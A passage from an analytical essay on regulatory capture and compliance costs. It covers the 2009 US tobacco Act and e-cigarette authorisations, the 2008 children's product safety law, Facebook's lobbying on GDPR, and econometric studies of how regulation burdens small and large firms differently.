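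Under the Act, a company also needs the FDA's permission to claim that a product is less harmful. This could keep a small company from advertising its only advantage over a famous brand. Philip Morris presented this part of the law as a benefit. Its spokesman told NPR that the Act would create "a framework" for developing less harmful products.

Other clauses do not fit the idea that the law was written for Marlboro. The Act banned most flavoured cigarettes but allowed menthol, which protected Lorillard's main brand, Newport. It charged companies for the FDA's work in proportion to their market share, so small firms did not pay proportionally more. The Act also pre-empted state rules on what goes into a cigarette. *Compromise or Capitulation*, a critique in PLoS Medicine, calls pre-emption a key industry strategy for preventing strong tobacco control, but one national standard would have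 suited small manufacturers too.

The law Philip Morris supported was clearly milder than the rule it had fought in court, which might have led to a ban on cigarettes. Under the law, only Congress could ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine, and the FDA could not raise the minimum age for buying them above 18. The company passes the first two parts of the four-part test, but its view of regulation may have changed less than its reversal suggests.

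A lawyer quoted in Alston & Bird's *Marc Scheineson Quoted by Dow Jones* (2009) thought that Philip Morris was "rolling the dice" and expected to survive whatever the FDA did, while weaker competitors might not. Philip Morris did not gain market share. It still sold about half of American cigarettes ten years later, and its share had slipped to about 47% by 2023 as smokers turned to cheaper brands. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, which left two companies with more than four-fifths of sales, but both Reynolds and Lorillard had opposed the law. Market shares may have stayed stable because the Act froze the market, or because the business was declining and its customers were loyal, and there is no similar market without the law for comparison.

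### The same rules for e-cigarettes

The Act at first covered only cigarettes, loose tobacco for making them, and smokeless tobacco such as snuff. It let the FDA add other tobacco products, and in 2016 the agency added nearly all of them, including e-cigarettes. Hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States in February 2007, so almost every one counted as new. Their makers had no older product to compare them to, so they had to file full applications. As with medicines, a maker had to pay for the evidence before knowing whether it could sell the product.

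Altria can hardly have planned this when it began lobbying in 2000, years before e-cigarettes reached American shops. In 2015 it backed a bill that would have replaced the February 2007 date with a later one for e-cigarettes. The change would have spared its small competitors' products, as well as its own, from the application rule, which is hard to reconcile with Altria wanting to use that rule against them.

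The FDA first gave companies until August 2018 to apply for products already on sale, then extended the deadline to 2022. A federal judge in Maryland threw out the extension after paediatricians sued, and the final deadline was 9 September 2020.

In 2016 the FDA estimated that an application would cost roughly $130,000 on average for a bottled liquid and $470,000 for a device. A shop that mixed 40 liquids would have needed about $5 million, however few bottles it sold. The money pays for chemical and toxicological tests, studies of how users absorb nicotine, and estimates of cancer risk. For flavoured products, the FDA also wants evidence that the flavour helps adult smokers. Helix Innovations writes that its applications, and those of its sister company NJOY, were thousands of pages long.

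Companies nevertheless applied for more than 25 million products in 2020 and 2021, compared with just over 1,000 in the previous two years, according to *Tobacco Products*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. At $130,000 each, those applications would have cost more than $3 trillion, so most cannot have contained the tests the FDA had in mind. An application that could succeed still cost far more than a minimal one. Each flavour and strength also counts as a separate product, so the total is a poor guide to how many firms applied.

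By October 2021 the FDA had refused about 6.4 million applications without a full review, decided another 1.2 million and authorised three products. Reviews of almost 132,000 applications from the surge were still unfinished at the end of 2025. From 2018 to 2025 a review took 507 days on average, more than the 180 the Act allows.

### Who received permission

Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes First Menthol Vapes* reported that in June 2024 every e-cigarette the FDA had authorised belonged to a large tobacco company, and that dozens of small American manufacturers were challenging the FDA's denials of their applications in court. The dates in the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* complicate critics' frequent argument that this pattern proves the application rule favours big tobacco.

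| Brand | First authorised | Owner at the time | Owner in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuse | October 2021 | R.J. Reynolds | R.J. Reynolds |
| Logic | March 2022 | Japan Tobacco | Japan Tobacco |
| NJOY | April 2022 | NJOY (independent) | Altria |
| JUUL | July 2025 | Juul Labs | Juul Labs |
| Glas | Spring 2026 | Glas | Glas |

After losing nearly all of the $12.8 billion it had invested in Juul, Altria entered the legal e-cigarette market by buying NJOY, a small independent company whose products the FDA had first authorised a year earlier. The purchase suggests that an authorisation had become worth paying for, as a trucking certificate was before 1980.

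Being a large company did not guarantee approval either. The FDA denied applications for blu e-cigarettes from Fontem, part of the tobacco company Imperial Brands, on five dates between 2022 and 2025, and the list shows no authorisation for Fontem. The FDA also refused several of Reynolds's menthol products.

HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026) counted 45 e-cigarettes that companies could lawfully sell as of May 2026. This number counts each device, flavour and strength separately, and Vaping360's *Updated List of FDA-Authorized Vapes* found only six devices available to buyers. The four newest products were refills from Glas, an independent California company, and two of them were the first fruit flavours the FDA had allowed. In late August the agency authorised three more products, all from Juul.

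On 19 August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the FDA's denials of flavoured e-cigarettes from several smaller manufacturers. The FDA had required them to prove that their flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did. According to LAW.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), the court held that the agency should have consulted the public before adopting this standard. The ruling affects more than 1.2 million products, according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026). It sends the applications back to the FDA but does not authorise any of the products.

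A separate case concerned nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip. A Florida judge found that the FDA had probably acted illegally by requiring costly tests without analysing their effect on small businesses, according to Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*.

The application rule kept many small manufacturers out of the legal market and delayed others for years. Excluding some of their products may have been justified, because sweet flavours can attract teenagers who have never smoked. The Act requires the FDA to weigh that risk against the benefit to smokers who switch.

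### The illegal market

Most e-cigarette sellers ignored the rule. GAO (2026) reports that more than 6,000 types were on sale in the United States in March, when the FDA had authorised 39. Many are disposable devices from China. Burr (2026), in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*, cites an estimate that 86% of e-cigarettes in America are illicit. Burr is a former senator from North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state, and he wants the FDA to approve more products, but GAO's count also suggests a very large illegal market.

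Compliance costs are a barrier to entry only for firms that comply. Suppose a legal manufacturer spends $5 million on applications and sells a million devices. It has to recover $5 on each device and may sell only the flavours that the FDA has approved. An importer who never applies saves the $5 and can sell mango, mint or any other flavour customers like. The rule then hurts small manufacturers that comply, because they must pay for applications and also compete with sellers that don't.

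Large companies lose sales in the same way. Altria's subsidiaries say the rule gives illegal sellers an advantage. Two Texas shops that joined their lawsuit also say they stock nicotine products legally and are losing customers, or do not know how to use their shelf space. In the 2000s, Philip Morris hoped regulation would reduce illegal competition in cigarettes. Slow approvals of e-cigarettes have instead left unmet demand, which illegal sellers supply.

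Enforcement has been modest for a market of this size. The Justice Department and the FDA set up a joint task force in June 2024. According to *Most E-Cigarettes Sold in the U.S. Are Illegal*, the task force seized 3 million products worth $76 million in October 2024, 2 million in Chicago in February 2025, and more than 2 million across seven states in September 2025. GAO's count of 6,000 types came six months after the last of these seizures. The FDA also has trouble finding out who makes the products, because only domestic manufacturers have to register with it. In June 2026 it proposed requiring foreign manufacturers to register too.

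In May 2026 the FDA partly gave way, announcing that it would generally not prioritise action against an unauthorised e-cigarette or pouch if the maker's application had passed the first two stages of review. The application must date from November 2021 or later, according to the National Law Review. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called the policy a "free pass" for the largest tobacco companies, and paediatricians and parents sued to stop it. But the policy also helps smaller companies whose applications get that far. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured liquid, asked to defend the policy in court because its products might otherwise have to be withdrawn from sale.

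On 2 September 2026, Altria sued in a Texas court to strike down the FDA's 2021 rule on what an application must contain. Its subsidiaries say they still want "high standards and rigorous science", but 45 of their applications for nicotine pouches have been pending since May 2020. Altria had made similar objections in 2019, when it asked the FDA for simpler applications. Simpler applications would also make it easier for small companies to enter the market. Altria can tolerate slow approvals in cigarettes, where it owns the leading brand, but it is trying to catch up in e-cigarettes and pouches.

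Reynolds, which had opposed the 2009 Act, has asked to join Altria's suit. On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it might replace the 2021 rule, citing the growth of the illegal market as one reason.

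## Toy makers and internet companies, 2007 to 2022

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys contaminated with lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Mattel, the largest American toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled more than 2 million toys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*. That September the largest toy makers asked the federal government to require safety testing.

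Toy makers probably supported regulation mainly to win back parents, who can't see whether paint contains lead. Congress was also under pressure to act, so the industry had reason to ask for rules it could accept.

There is no clear evidence that Mattel or its large competitors had fought compulsory testing before the toy makers' request, though that request is often described as a change of sides. Most American toy standards had been voluntary since the 1970s, and the industry had helped to write them. Toy makers were presumably content with that arrangement, but this falls short of opposing a law, so they do not clearly meet the first part of the four-part test.

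### One test, two sizes of firm

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008 set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It also made the voluntary toy standards compulsory. Anyone who made products for children aged 12 or under had to send samples to a laboratory recognised by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator.

Testing could cost from several hundred dollars to many thousands. Suppose the tests for a wooden train cost $1,000. A workshop that sells 200 trains at $25 each would spend a fifth of its revenue from them on testing. If Mattel sold a million, the tests would cost it a tenth of a cent per train. Mattel had far more products to test, but its quarterly revenue was $880 million, according to *CPSIA* (2010), the blog of Learning Resources, a smaller toy company that campaigned against the law.

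Reason's *Plastic Politics* reports that most small makers did not know about the law until it was too late to object. Dimsdale (2010) interviewed Jill Chuckas for *The repercussions of the Product Safety Improvement Act*. Chuckas made bibs, balls and nap mats by hand and thought the law created too many obstacles.

Mattel did not have to pay outside laboratories. The Act allowed a company to use its own laboratory if it could show the CPSC that managers had no undue influence over the results and that the tests protected consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory's would. Mattel "pushed hard" for this clause, according to Claims Journal (2009), and spent $1 million doing so, according to Reason. By then it had run its own laboratories for about 25 years, according to California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*. The CPSC approved seven of them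 in the summer of 2009, just as a grace period on testing ended for the rest of the industry, and two more in April 2010.

This clause is the best evidence that Mattel shaped the law to its own advantage, but it is stronger evidence that Mattel wanted to save money than that it wanted to make testing expensive for others. Any company could apply, but a workshop that could hardly afford one test was not going to build a laboratory. Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, said the permission gave Mattel a competitive advantage and called it "really ironic", given Mattel's part in the recalls. But Mattel would have wanted to use laboratories it already owned even if it had no small competitors. The meatpackers' refusal to pay for inspectors showed a similar wish to save money.

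Small makers then organised. The Handmade Toy Alliance complained that the law required outside tests of every children's product except those of a company that had recalled 12.7 million toys since 2007. (That total includes recalls for hazards other than lead.) In August 2011 Congress exempted small batches from outside testing for many of the rules. To qualify, a maker could have no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products and make no more than 7,500 units of the product a year. It still had to obey those rules, and it still needed outside tests for the most serious dangers, such as lead paint and small parts that a child could choke on. Congress also applied each new lead limit only to goods manufactured after the limit took effect, so shops did not have to throw away old stock.

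The exemption removed much of the disadvantage for the smallest workshops, but only after three years, and it did not help a firm with revenue of $2 million. Some firms probably closed or dropped products in the meantime, but nobody seems to have counted them, and it is unknown whether Mattel gained any sales as a result.

### Facebook against privacy law, 2012 to 2018

Facebook's early opposition is much better documented. In 2012 the European Commission proposed the law that became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An internal Facebook memo, which came out through a lawsuit, describes the company's executives lobbying against parts of the proposal at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2013.

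Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law* reports that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, urged Osborne, the British finance minister, to be "even more active and vocal" in the debate over the law. Her team praised a British government estimate of what the law would cost. They told the Irish prime minister, Enda Kenny, whose country was about to help steer the negotiations, that the draft threatened jobs and growth. A year later Sandberg thanked Kenny for his help and warned him that changes to privacy or tax law might lead Facebook to consider "different options for future investment and growth in Europe". Osborne says he did not lobby the EU as a result of the meeting, and Facebook says the leaked papers show one side of the story.

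Facebook wanted a single European privacy standard that was "not overly prescriptive". Its executives told Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible for the law, that they supported it. She replied that they only ever talked about the parts they disliked.

The memo is also evidence on whether Facebook could have foreseen the effect on small firms. In 2012 Facebook's Washington staff had courted Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, who then gave a speech against privacy regulation. He reminded his colleagues that startups employ "entrepreneurs and engineers, not compliance officers and attorneys". Marne Levine, who wrote the memo, was delighted with the speech. So Facebook's lobbyists knew the argument that privacy rules burden small firms, and they welcomed it as a reason for fewer rules.

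The lobbying continued after the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. European Commission records from 2015 to early 2018 show that Facebook objected to privacy law and to rules on illegal content, according to IAPP's *Advocates publish European Commission records of Facebook lobbying*.

In California, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart was promoting a ballot measure that would let people both find out what data large companies held about them and forbid its sale. Facebook, Google, AT&T, Verizon and Comcast each gave $200,000 to the campaign against it. CalMatters (2018) reported that opponents objected, among other things, to one state having its own rules.

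Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the California privacy measure on 11 April 2018, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was testifying to Congress. The month before, news had broken that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. KQED's *Facebook Says It Won't Put More Money Into Fighting California Privacy Measure* quotes an email in which Facebook still called the measure "flawed" and hoped the legislature would find a better solution. A spokesman for the industry's trade group said Facebook was withdrawing its money but still opposed the measure. In June the legislature passed a privacy law of its own, and Mactaggart withdrew the measure.

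### What the GDPR did to smaller firms

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers any company, wherever it is based, that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Companies need a legal ground for using the data, such as the person's consent, and people can ask to see, correct, delete or move their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

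Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, as they usually do, but the law's consent rules can also favour large internet companies. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that companies with a direct relationship to consumers have an advantage over third-party advertising firms. Facebook can ask a user for consent when she logs in, while an advertising company she has never heard of depends on a website to ask for it.

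In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg looked for such an advantage among the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, audience statistics and social-media buttons. They used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, each time as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. Within a week of the law taking effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

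Websites mostly dropped the smaller suppliers. Johnson and his colleagues measured this with a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, rose by 17% for all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising alone, from 348 to 436. Four equal suppliers would give an index of 2,500, and a monopoly would give 10,000. When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, they kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In social media, the equivalent figure for Facebook was 87.2%. Concentration rose no more among sites that asked visitors for consent, so the increase seems to have come from website owners choosing well-known suppliers and not from users refusing obscure ones.

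The overall concentration index was back at its old level by the end of 2018. Of the four largest categories, only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still more concentrated than before the law, by 6.3%. Weak enforcement may explain part of this reversal, since European regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020. Websites had also been adding suppliers for years before the law. The overall index was very low even at its peak, but it counts websites rather than money and treats suppliers of quite different services as one market.

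New apps are a more direct measure of entry. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, the number of available apps had fallen by about a third. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

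The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage. The loss of new apps probably matters more. Janßen and her colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers can't predict which apps will succeed. If so, a rule that discourages half of all new apps also discourages a large share of future successes.

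It is doubtful that the GDPR caused the mass exit. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing out old and poor-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect, and there was no similar drop in Apple's store. Janßen and her colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, because the law applies to developers all over the world. When they compared countries, they found that 42% of apps by European developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, against 38 to 50% in six countries outside Europe, so European apps did not stand out. They also found that apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter, but Google was also removing apps for privacy violations.

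The fall in entry is harder to dismiss because it also happened in Apple's store. It began before May 2018 in both stores, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law, or perhaps because something else was discouraging them. Apple, for instance, had begun rejecting apps built from commercial templates in 2017. Janßen and her colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those answers make it very likely that the law reduced entry, though probably by less than 47%.

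Studies of venture capital have a proper comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019 (INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). If monthly deals fell from 100 to 90 in the EU while rising from 100 to 120 in the United States, this method would estimate that GDPR reduced deals by 25%, since 90 is 25% less than 120. Their estimate was 26.1% overall, 30.3% for companies up to three years old, and about 31% for those that relied most on data.

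Something else might have held back European investment in 2018, but it would also have had to hurt data companies more. The results were similar when the economists compared Europe with the rest of the world instead of America.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes the finding look narrower by separating the deals by who led them. American-led deals in EU companies fell by 20.6%. EU-led deals fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant, so the true change may have been zero. Americans also became more likely to join deals that a European investor led. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from distant investors' uncertainty about an unfamiliar law, and less from the cost of obeying it. That uncertainty should fade as courts and regulators interpret the rules, but the newer study's data also stop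 in 2019, so they cannot show whether the Americans came back.

Together, the studies make it likely that the GDPR hurt small and new firms more than large ones in its first year. They provide much weaker evidence on whether the damage lasted.

### Facebook asks for new rules

Facebook spent at least five years trying to soften the GDPR before anyone could measure these effects. If Facebook had expected the GDPR to drive out its rivals, it would have had less reason to threaten Ireland with the loss of investment over the law. The law's effect on rivals is therefore no evidence that Facebook had wanted it in order to exclude them. At most, Facebook could have learned from the law's first months that regulation suited it.

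On 30 March 2019, ten months after the GDPR took effect, Zuckerberg published an article calling for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move one's data between services. *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* (Meyer, 2019) called it a "huge shift" that would have seemed absurd a year earlier. The article, which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *The internet needs new rules* (2019), recommended the GDPR as a model for other countries. Facebook thus meets the second part of the test more clearly than most companies, because it later praised a law it had lobbied against, although the final text already reflected some of that lobbying.

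Zuckerberg's proposals are mixed evidence on whether he wanted to keep out rivals. He wanted regulators to require companies to build systems to minimize harmful content, and wrote that Facebook had already built advanced ones. Building them would be a large fixed cost for a new social network. He also wanted every major internet service to report each quarter on how well it was removing harmful content, and Facebook already published reports of this kind. But he also asked for a right to move data between services, which should help newcomers by making it easier for users to leave the services they already use, and Facebook had the most users to lose.

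His clearest commercial interest was in uniform rules. He asked for a common global framework instead of regulation that "varies significantly by country and state". California's new law was due to take effect in January 2020, and other states were considering their own. He did not explicitly ask Congress in the article to pre-empt state laws, but the Internet Association, a trade group to which Facebook belonged, had done so in September 2018. Facebook's position on uniform rules had hardly changed since 2013, when it wanted a single standard in Europe, and it had also objected to separate rules when it was fighting the California measure.

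Facebook could also cheaply extend to other countries much of the GDPR compliance work it had already paid for, whereas a competitor that operated only in America would have to start from scratch. The textile mills had a similar reason to defend the cotton dust standard once they had bought the machinery. But Facebook's motive here is inferred from its position in the market. The leaked memo was written six years before Zuckerberg's article, so it does not show why he changed his mind, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had given him an obvious reason to look cooperative.

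In 2020 and 2021 Facebook ran a long advertising campaign for "updated internet regulations", arguing that the last comprehensive American law dated from 1996. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told a House committee that internet platforms should keep their legal protection from lawsuits over users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. Critics replied that Facebook could afford such systems but a startup could not. However, Zuckerberg had suggested that the definition of "adequate" could vary with a platform's size, which would be an odd proposal if the aim was to burden small competitors.

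By the end of 2022, Congress had passed neither that change nor a general privacy law, so the American rules Facebook asked for had kept no rivals out. Facebook had fought the European law, which probably did keep some out.

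## What studies of thousands of firms found, 2017 to 2026

The well-known cases are a selective sample because authors chose them knowing how they ended. Since 2017, economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying thousands of firms without first knowing which ones changed sides. They have too many documents to read, so they use programs to estimate what a rule costs or what a company wants, and their results depend on how accurate those estimates are.

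In 2017 James Bailey and Diana Thomas (not the Thomas who studied drug firms) used a database that measures regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules. They examined how growth in regulation affected the number of workplaces and employees in each industry, and whether small firms fared worse. They concluded that employment fell where regulation grew. In 2018 Goldschlag and Tabarrok argued that regulation had no effect on employment.

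Word counts are a poor measure of what regulation costs. A rule that uses "must" 300 times to describe a form may cost less to follow than one sentence that bans a solvent. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, Bailey calls a later study by Shikhar Singla "a much better version" of what he and Thomas had attempted, because it measures regulation in dollars.

### Singla's estimate of compliance costs

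American agencies must estimate the cost of a major rule and state whether it affects small firms. For *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, Singla (2023) collected 3,035 significant rules from 1970 to 2018 on matters such as pollution, workplace safety and food safety. Most were expected to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Agencies do not publish costs for rules that control prices or entry, so the data exclude controls like the old trucking certificates.

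Singla used agencies' exact figures for the yearly cost of 400 rules to train a program to estimate the cost of the other rules from their text. In tests, its estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the agencies' figures, compared with 0.14 for a count of restrictive words.

A second program, which matched rules to industries, was less reliable. Singla's accuracy figures imply that only about one in six of its positive matches agreed with the industries named in the document. Some of the other matches may still be right, since a rule can apply to an industry it does not name. Random mismatches would also be more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

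Singla then divided each rule's cost equally among the workplaces that had to obey it, leaving out any small ones the agency had exempted. On this measure, rules adopted since 1970 cost firms almost $1 trillion a year by 2018, about 5% of GDP. The average cost was $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large ones.

Dividing each rule's cost equally among workplaces partly creates that gap. If a rule costs $1 million and covers 100 workplaces, each is assigned $10,000. That is $1,000 per employee at a workplace with ten people and $10 at one with a thousand, even if the larger workplace must buy far more equipment. The two averages therefore show what firms would pay if no compliance cost varied with a workplace's size. Even on this assumption, small firms had the lower cost per employee until the late 1990s, because so many rules exempted them.

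### What happened when costs rose

The better evidence is what happened to workplaces after costs went up. Singla compared small and large workplaces in the same industry, state and year, so that a recession or a fall in demand for the industry's products would not distort the result. For employment from 1977 to 2016, the estimate was

log(employees) = 0.014 × log(cost) − 0.029 × log(cost) × small + controls

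Here "small" is 1 for a small workplace and 0 for a large one, so the effect of cost is 0.014 for large workplaces and −0.015 for small ones. If costs double, employment rises by about 1% at large workplaces and falls by about 1% at small ones. (Singla gives 1.4% and 1.5%, which slightly overstates what the coefficients imply for a doubling.)

After 1996, workplaces with fewer than 100 employees did worse, those with more than 1,000 did better, and those of sizes in between showed no clear change. These data classify each workplace by its own size, so a coffee shop in a national chain counts as small, but Singla found a similar pattern among companies listed on the stock market.

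Cheap imports or new technology might have closed small plants while agencies were writing new rules. To test for this, Singla repeated part of the analysis with rules that agencies proposed but never adopted. If agencies tended to propose rules for industries that were already consolidating, the abandoned rules should have predicted consolidation too.

When adopted rules raised small firms' costs relative to large firms', workplaces with more than 1,000 employees gained a larger share of employment, with a coefficient of 0.028. For abandoned rules, the coefficient was 0.000. This is good evidence that the adopted rules caused the shift, although agencies do not abandon rules at random. They may drop the ones that would have hurt small firms most, after those firms complain.

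Singla also claims that regulation explains part of the rise in American firms' market power: 37% when measured by the markups (prices relative to the cost of an extra unit) of the largest tenth of firms, and 31% when measured by industry concentration. The calculation multiplies the estimated effect of compliance costs on market power by the rise in those costs between the first and last five years of the data, then divides the result by the actual rise in market power. For example, if compliance costs rose enough to raise markups by 8%, and markups actually rose by 22%, regulation would explain 36% of the rise.

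This is much less certain than the comparison of workplaces because it scales up differences between firms of different sizes to the whole economy over several decades. The link between regulation and market power also changed over time. Before 1996, industries where small firms bore relatively higher costs had lower prices and slightly higher productivity, but after 1996 they had higher prices and lower productivity.

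### Comments on proposed rules

Singla collected the comments that listed companies sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2018. A program trained on positions recorded by MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics, sorted the comments into support and opposition. Singla concludes that large firms oppose regulation in general but push for rules that hurt small firms.

Singla writes that large firms have a 64.5% probability of opposing rules that spare small firms and an 81% probability of favouring rules that also cover them. These figures come from coefficients of −0.645 and 0.810, which compare large firms with other firms. They are probably not probabilities, because the margin of error around the second runs from about 0.13 to 1.49 and a probability cannot exceed 1. If the coefficients come from a logistic model, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, large firms' odds of supporting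 a rule were about half those of other firms when the rule spared small firms, and slightly more than double when it covered them.

The claim that large firms oppose regulation in general is also doubtful. About 70% of the comments concerned rules that also covered small firms. If large firms really favoured 81% of those rules, they favoured most of the rules they commented on.

A more careful study compared different firms' comments on the same rule. Support rose with firm size, and rose faster when the rule cost small firms relatively more. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern. But a firm that simply resents obeying a rule its competitors can ignore would behave the same way, as the big meatpackers did in 1906 when they complained that small firms escaped inspection.

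### Macedoni and Weinberger's lobbying reports

Macedoni and Weinberger began with a prediction. In their model, a rule that raises fixed costs drives out the least productive firms, and the survivors take over their customers. In the simplest case, where every firm has the same fixed cost, a survivor gains if

its sales ÷ the smallest survivor's sales > κ / (κ − σ + 1)

Here σ measures how readily customers switch between products, and κ measures how alike firms are in productivity. If both are 4, a firm gains only if it sells more than four times as much as the smallest survivor. The right-hand side also equals the average firm's sales relative to the smallest survivor's, so the firms that gain are those with above-average sales, about 16% of the industry in this example.

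To test the prediction, Macedoni and Weinberger used the reports that companies must file when they lobby the federal government. A report must describe the subject of the lobbying but need not say which side the company took. Listed companies filed 127,850 reports from 1999 to 2020 on subjects such as the environment, labour, copyright and trade. Macedoni and Weinberger read 3,086 of these by hand, choosing ones with words such as "support" or "against", and judged that 1,434 supported stricter regulation, 387 opposed it, and 1,265 were unclear.

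Macedoni and Weinberger used ChatGPT for the rest. In the 2024 version of the study, they used its data-analysis tool to build two conventional classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts by how often each word appears, rather than having the language model read the reports. Such programs largely ignore word order, which can make it hard to tell support for regulation from opposition. One company reported its "support" for a congressional resolution that rejected an Environmental Protection Agency finding on greenhouse gases, so it was opposing regulation.

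The two classifiers agreed with the hand-coding in 81% and 86% of test cases. These rates may overstate their accuracy, because many of the hand-read reports repeated the same text from year to year. Unless Macedoni and Weinberger removed the duplicates, some of the test texts were also in the training data.

The classifiers' performance on the remaining reports is a bigger concern. Only 8,168 of the 127,850 reports contained explicit words of support or opposition, yet each classifier assigned a position to more than 33,000. At least 25,000 of those had none of the words that Macedoni and Weinberger used to choose which reports to read. The classifiers labelled about 97% of the reports to which they assigned a position as support, compared with 79% of the hand-read reports that took a position. They may have defaulted to the most common label when the text contained little evidence of a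 position.

In a 2026 version, Macedoni and Weinberger say they used large language models to classify just over 20,000 reports. In ProMarket, they report an accuracy of 86 to 87% and no systematic bias in a separate hand-checked sample. A language model that reads whole sentences should classify the greenhouse-gas resolution more accurately, but it still cannot find a position in a report that only lists the names of bills.

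### How much size matters

In the 2024 version, larger firms were only slightly more likely to support stricter rules. In the main estimate, a firm with ten times the sales of another was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support them.

The effect looks much larger when the comparison holds physical capital constant. A firm with ten times as many employees and the same capital was about 5 percentage points more likely to support regulation. For a firm with ten times as much of both, the difference was only 0.7 points, because having more capital made firms more likely to oppose regulation.

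The main result of the 2026 version, which also holds capital (plant and equipment) constant, is that support is 12 percentage points higher for a firm at the 75th percentile of sales than for one at the 25th. Firms with higher sales usually have more capital too, so the actual gap between large and small firms is probably narrower.

Size mattered more in concentrated industries, as the model predicts. The 2024 estimates imply that having ten times the sales raised the chance of support by about 0.7 percentage points at a concentration index of 500 and by about 4 points at 2,500, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. The pattern was clear in information companies and in trade and transport, but in manufacturing, which supplied about half the observations, the number of employees made no difference. Most of the well-known historical cases after the railroads and utilities involve manufacturers.

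Macedoni and Weinberger suggest that firms with a lot of capital or debt oppose regulation because they find it harder to adapt. A chemical company may have to rebuild equipment that has no other use, and one already deep in debt will find it harder to borrow the money. In line with this, the link between having a lot of capital and opposing regulation was weaker when other industries could use a firm's equipment. Firms that relied more on intangible assets, such as software and patents, were more likely to support regulation. DuPont wanted a long transition while it still had usable CFC plants, which also fits their explanation.

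The theory behind this result is weaker than the evidence. Macedoni and Weinberger obtained the prediction by changing their model so that the government wants to spare firms with high fixed costs, which comes close to assuming the answer.

They also tested other reasons why large firms might support regulation, including a wish to shape the rules, advertise quality or improve their reputation. The effect of size remained after they adjusted for lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of social responsibility. But those measures would not identify a firm that backed a mild rule to head off a harsher one, or that wanted one national rule instead of fifty state rules.

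### The burden on mid-sized firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured compliance costs through wages. They used government descriptions of each occupation to estimate how much of the job is spent complying with regulations, which is most of the day for a compliance officer but only part of it for a nurse. They then applied these estimates to the wages paid by more than a million businesses.

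*Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses* (2024) puts the total cost, including equipment, at $289 billion in 2014. Firms with about 500 employees spent 47% more per employee than small firms and 18% more than large ones. Large firms therefore spent about 25% more per employee than small ones, the opposite of Singla's ranking.

The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three reasons, proposed by Trebbi and his colleagues, why the costs of regulation vary with firm size: fixed costs, exemptions for small firms, and enforcement that differs by size. Exemptions help explain why costs rise between small and mid-sized firms, and fixed costs help explain why they fall again between mid-sized and large ones.

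The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Singla used agencies' cost forecasts for major federal rules and assumed all workplaces under a rule pay the same. Trebbi and his colleagues estimated what firms actually spend on staff to comply with all kinds of regulation. Singla also counted listed companies with up to 499 employees as small, which puts some of the most heavily burdened firms in the small group.

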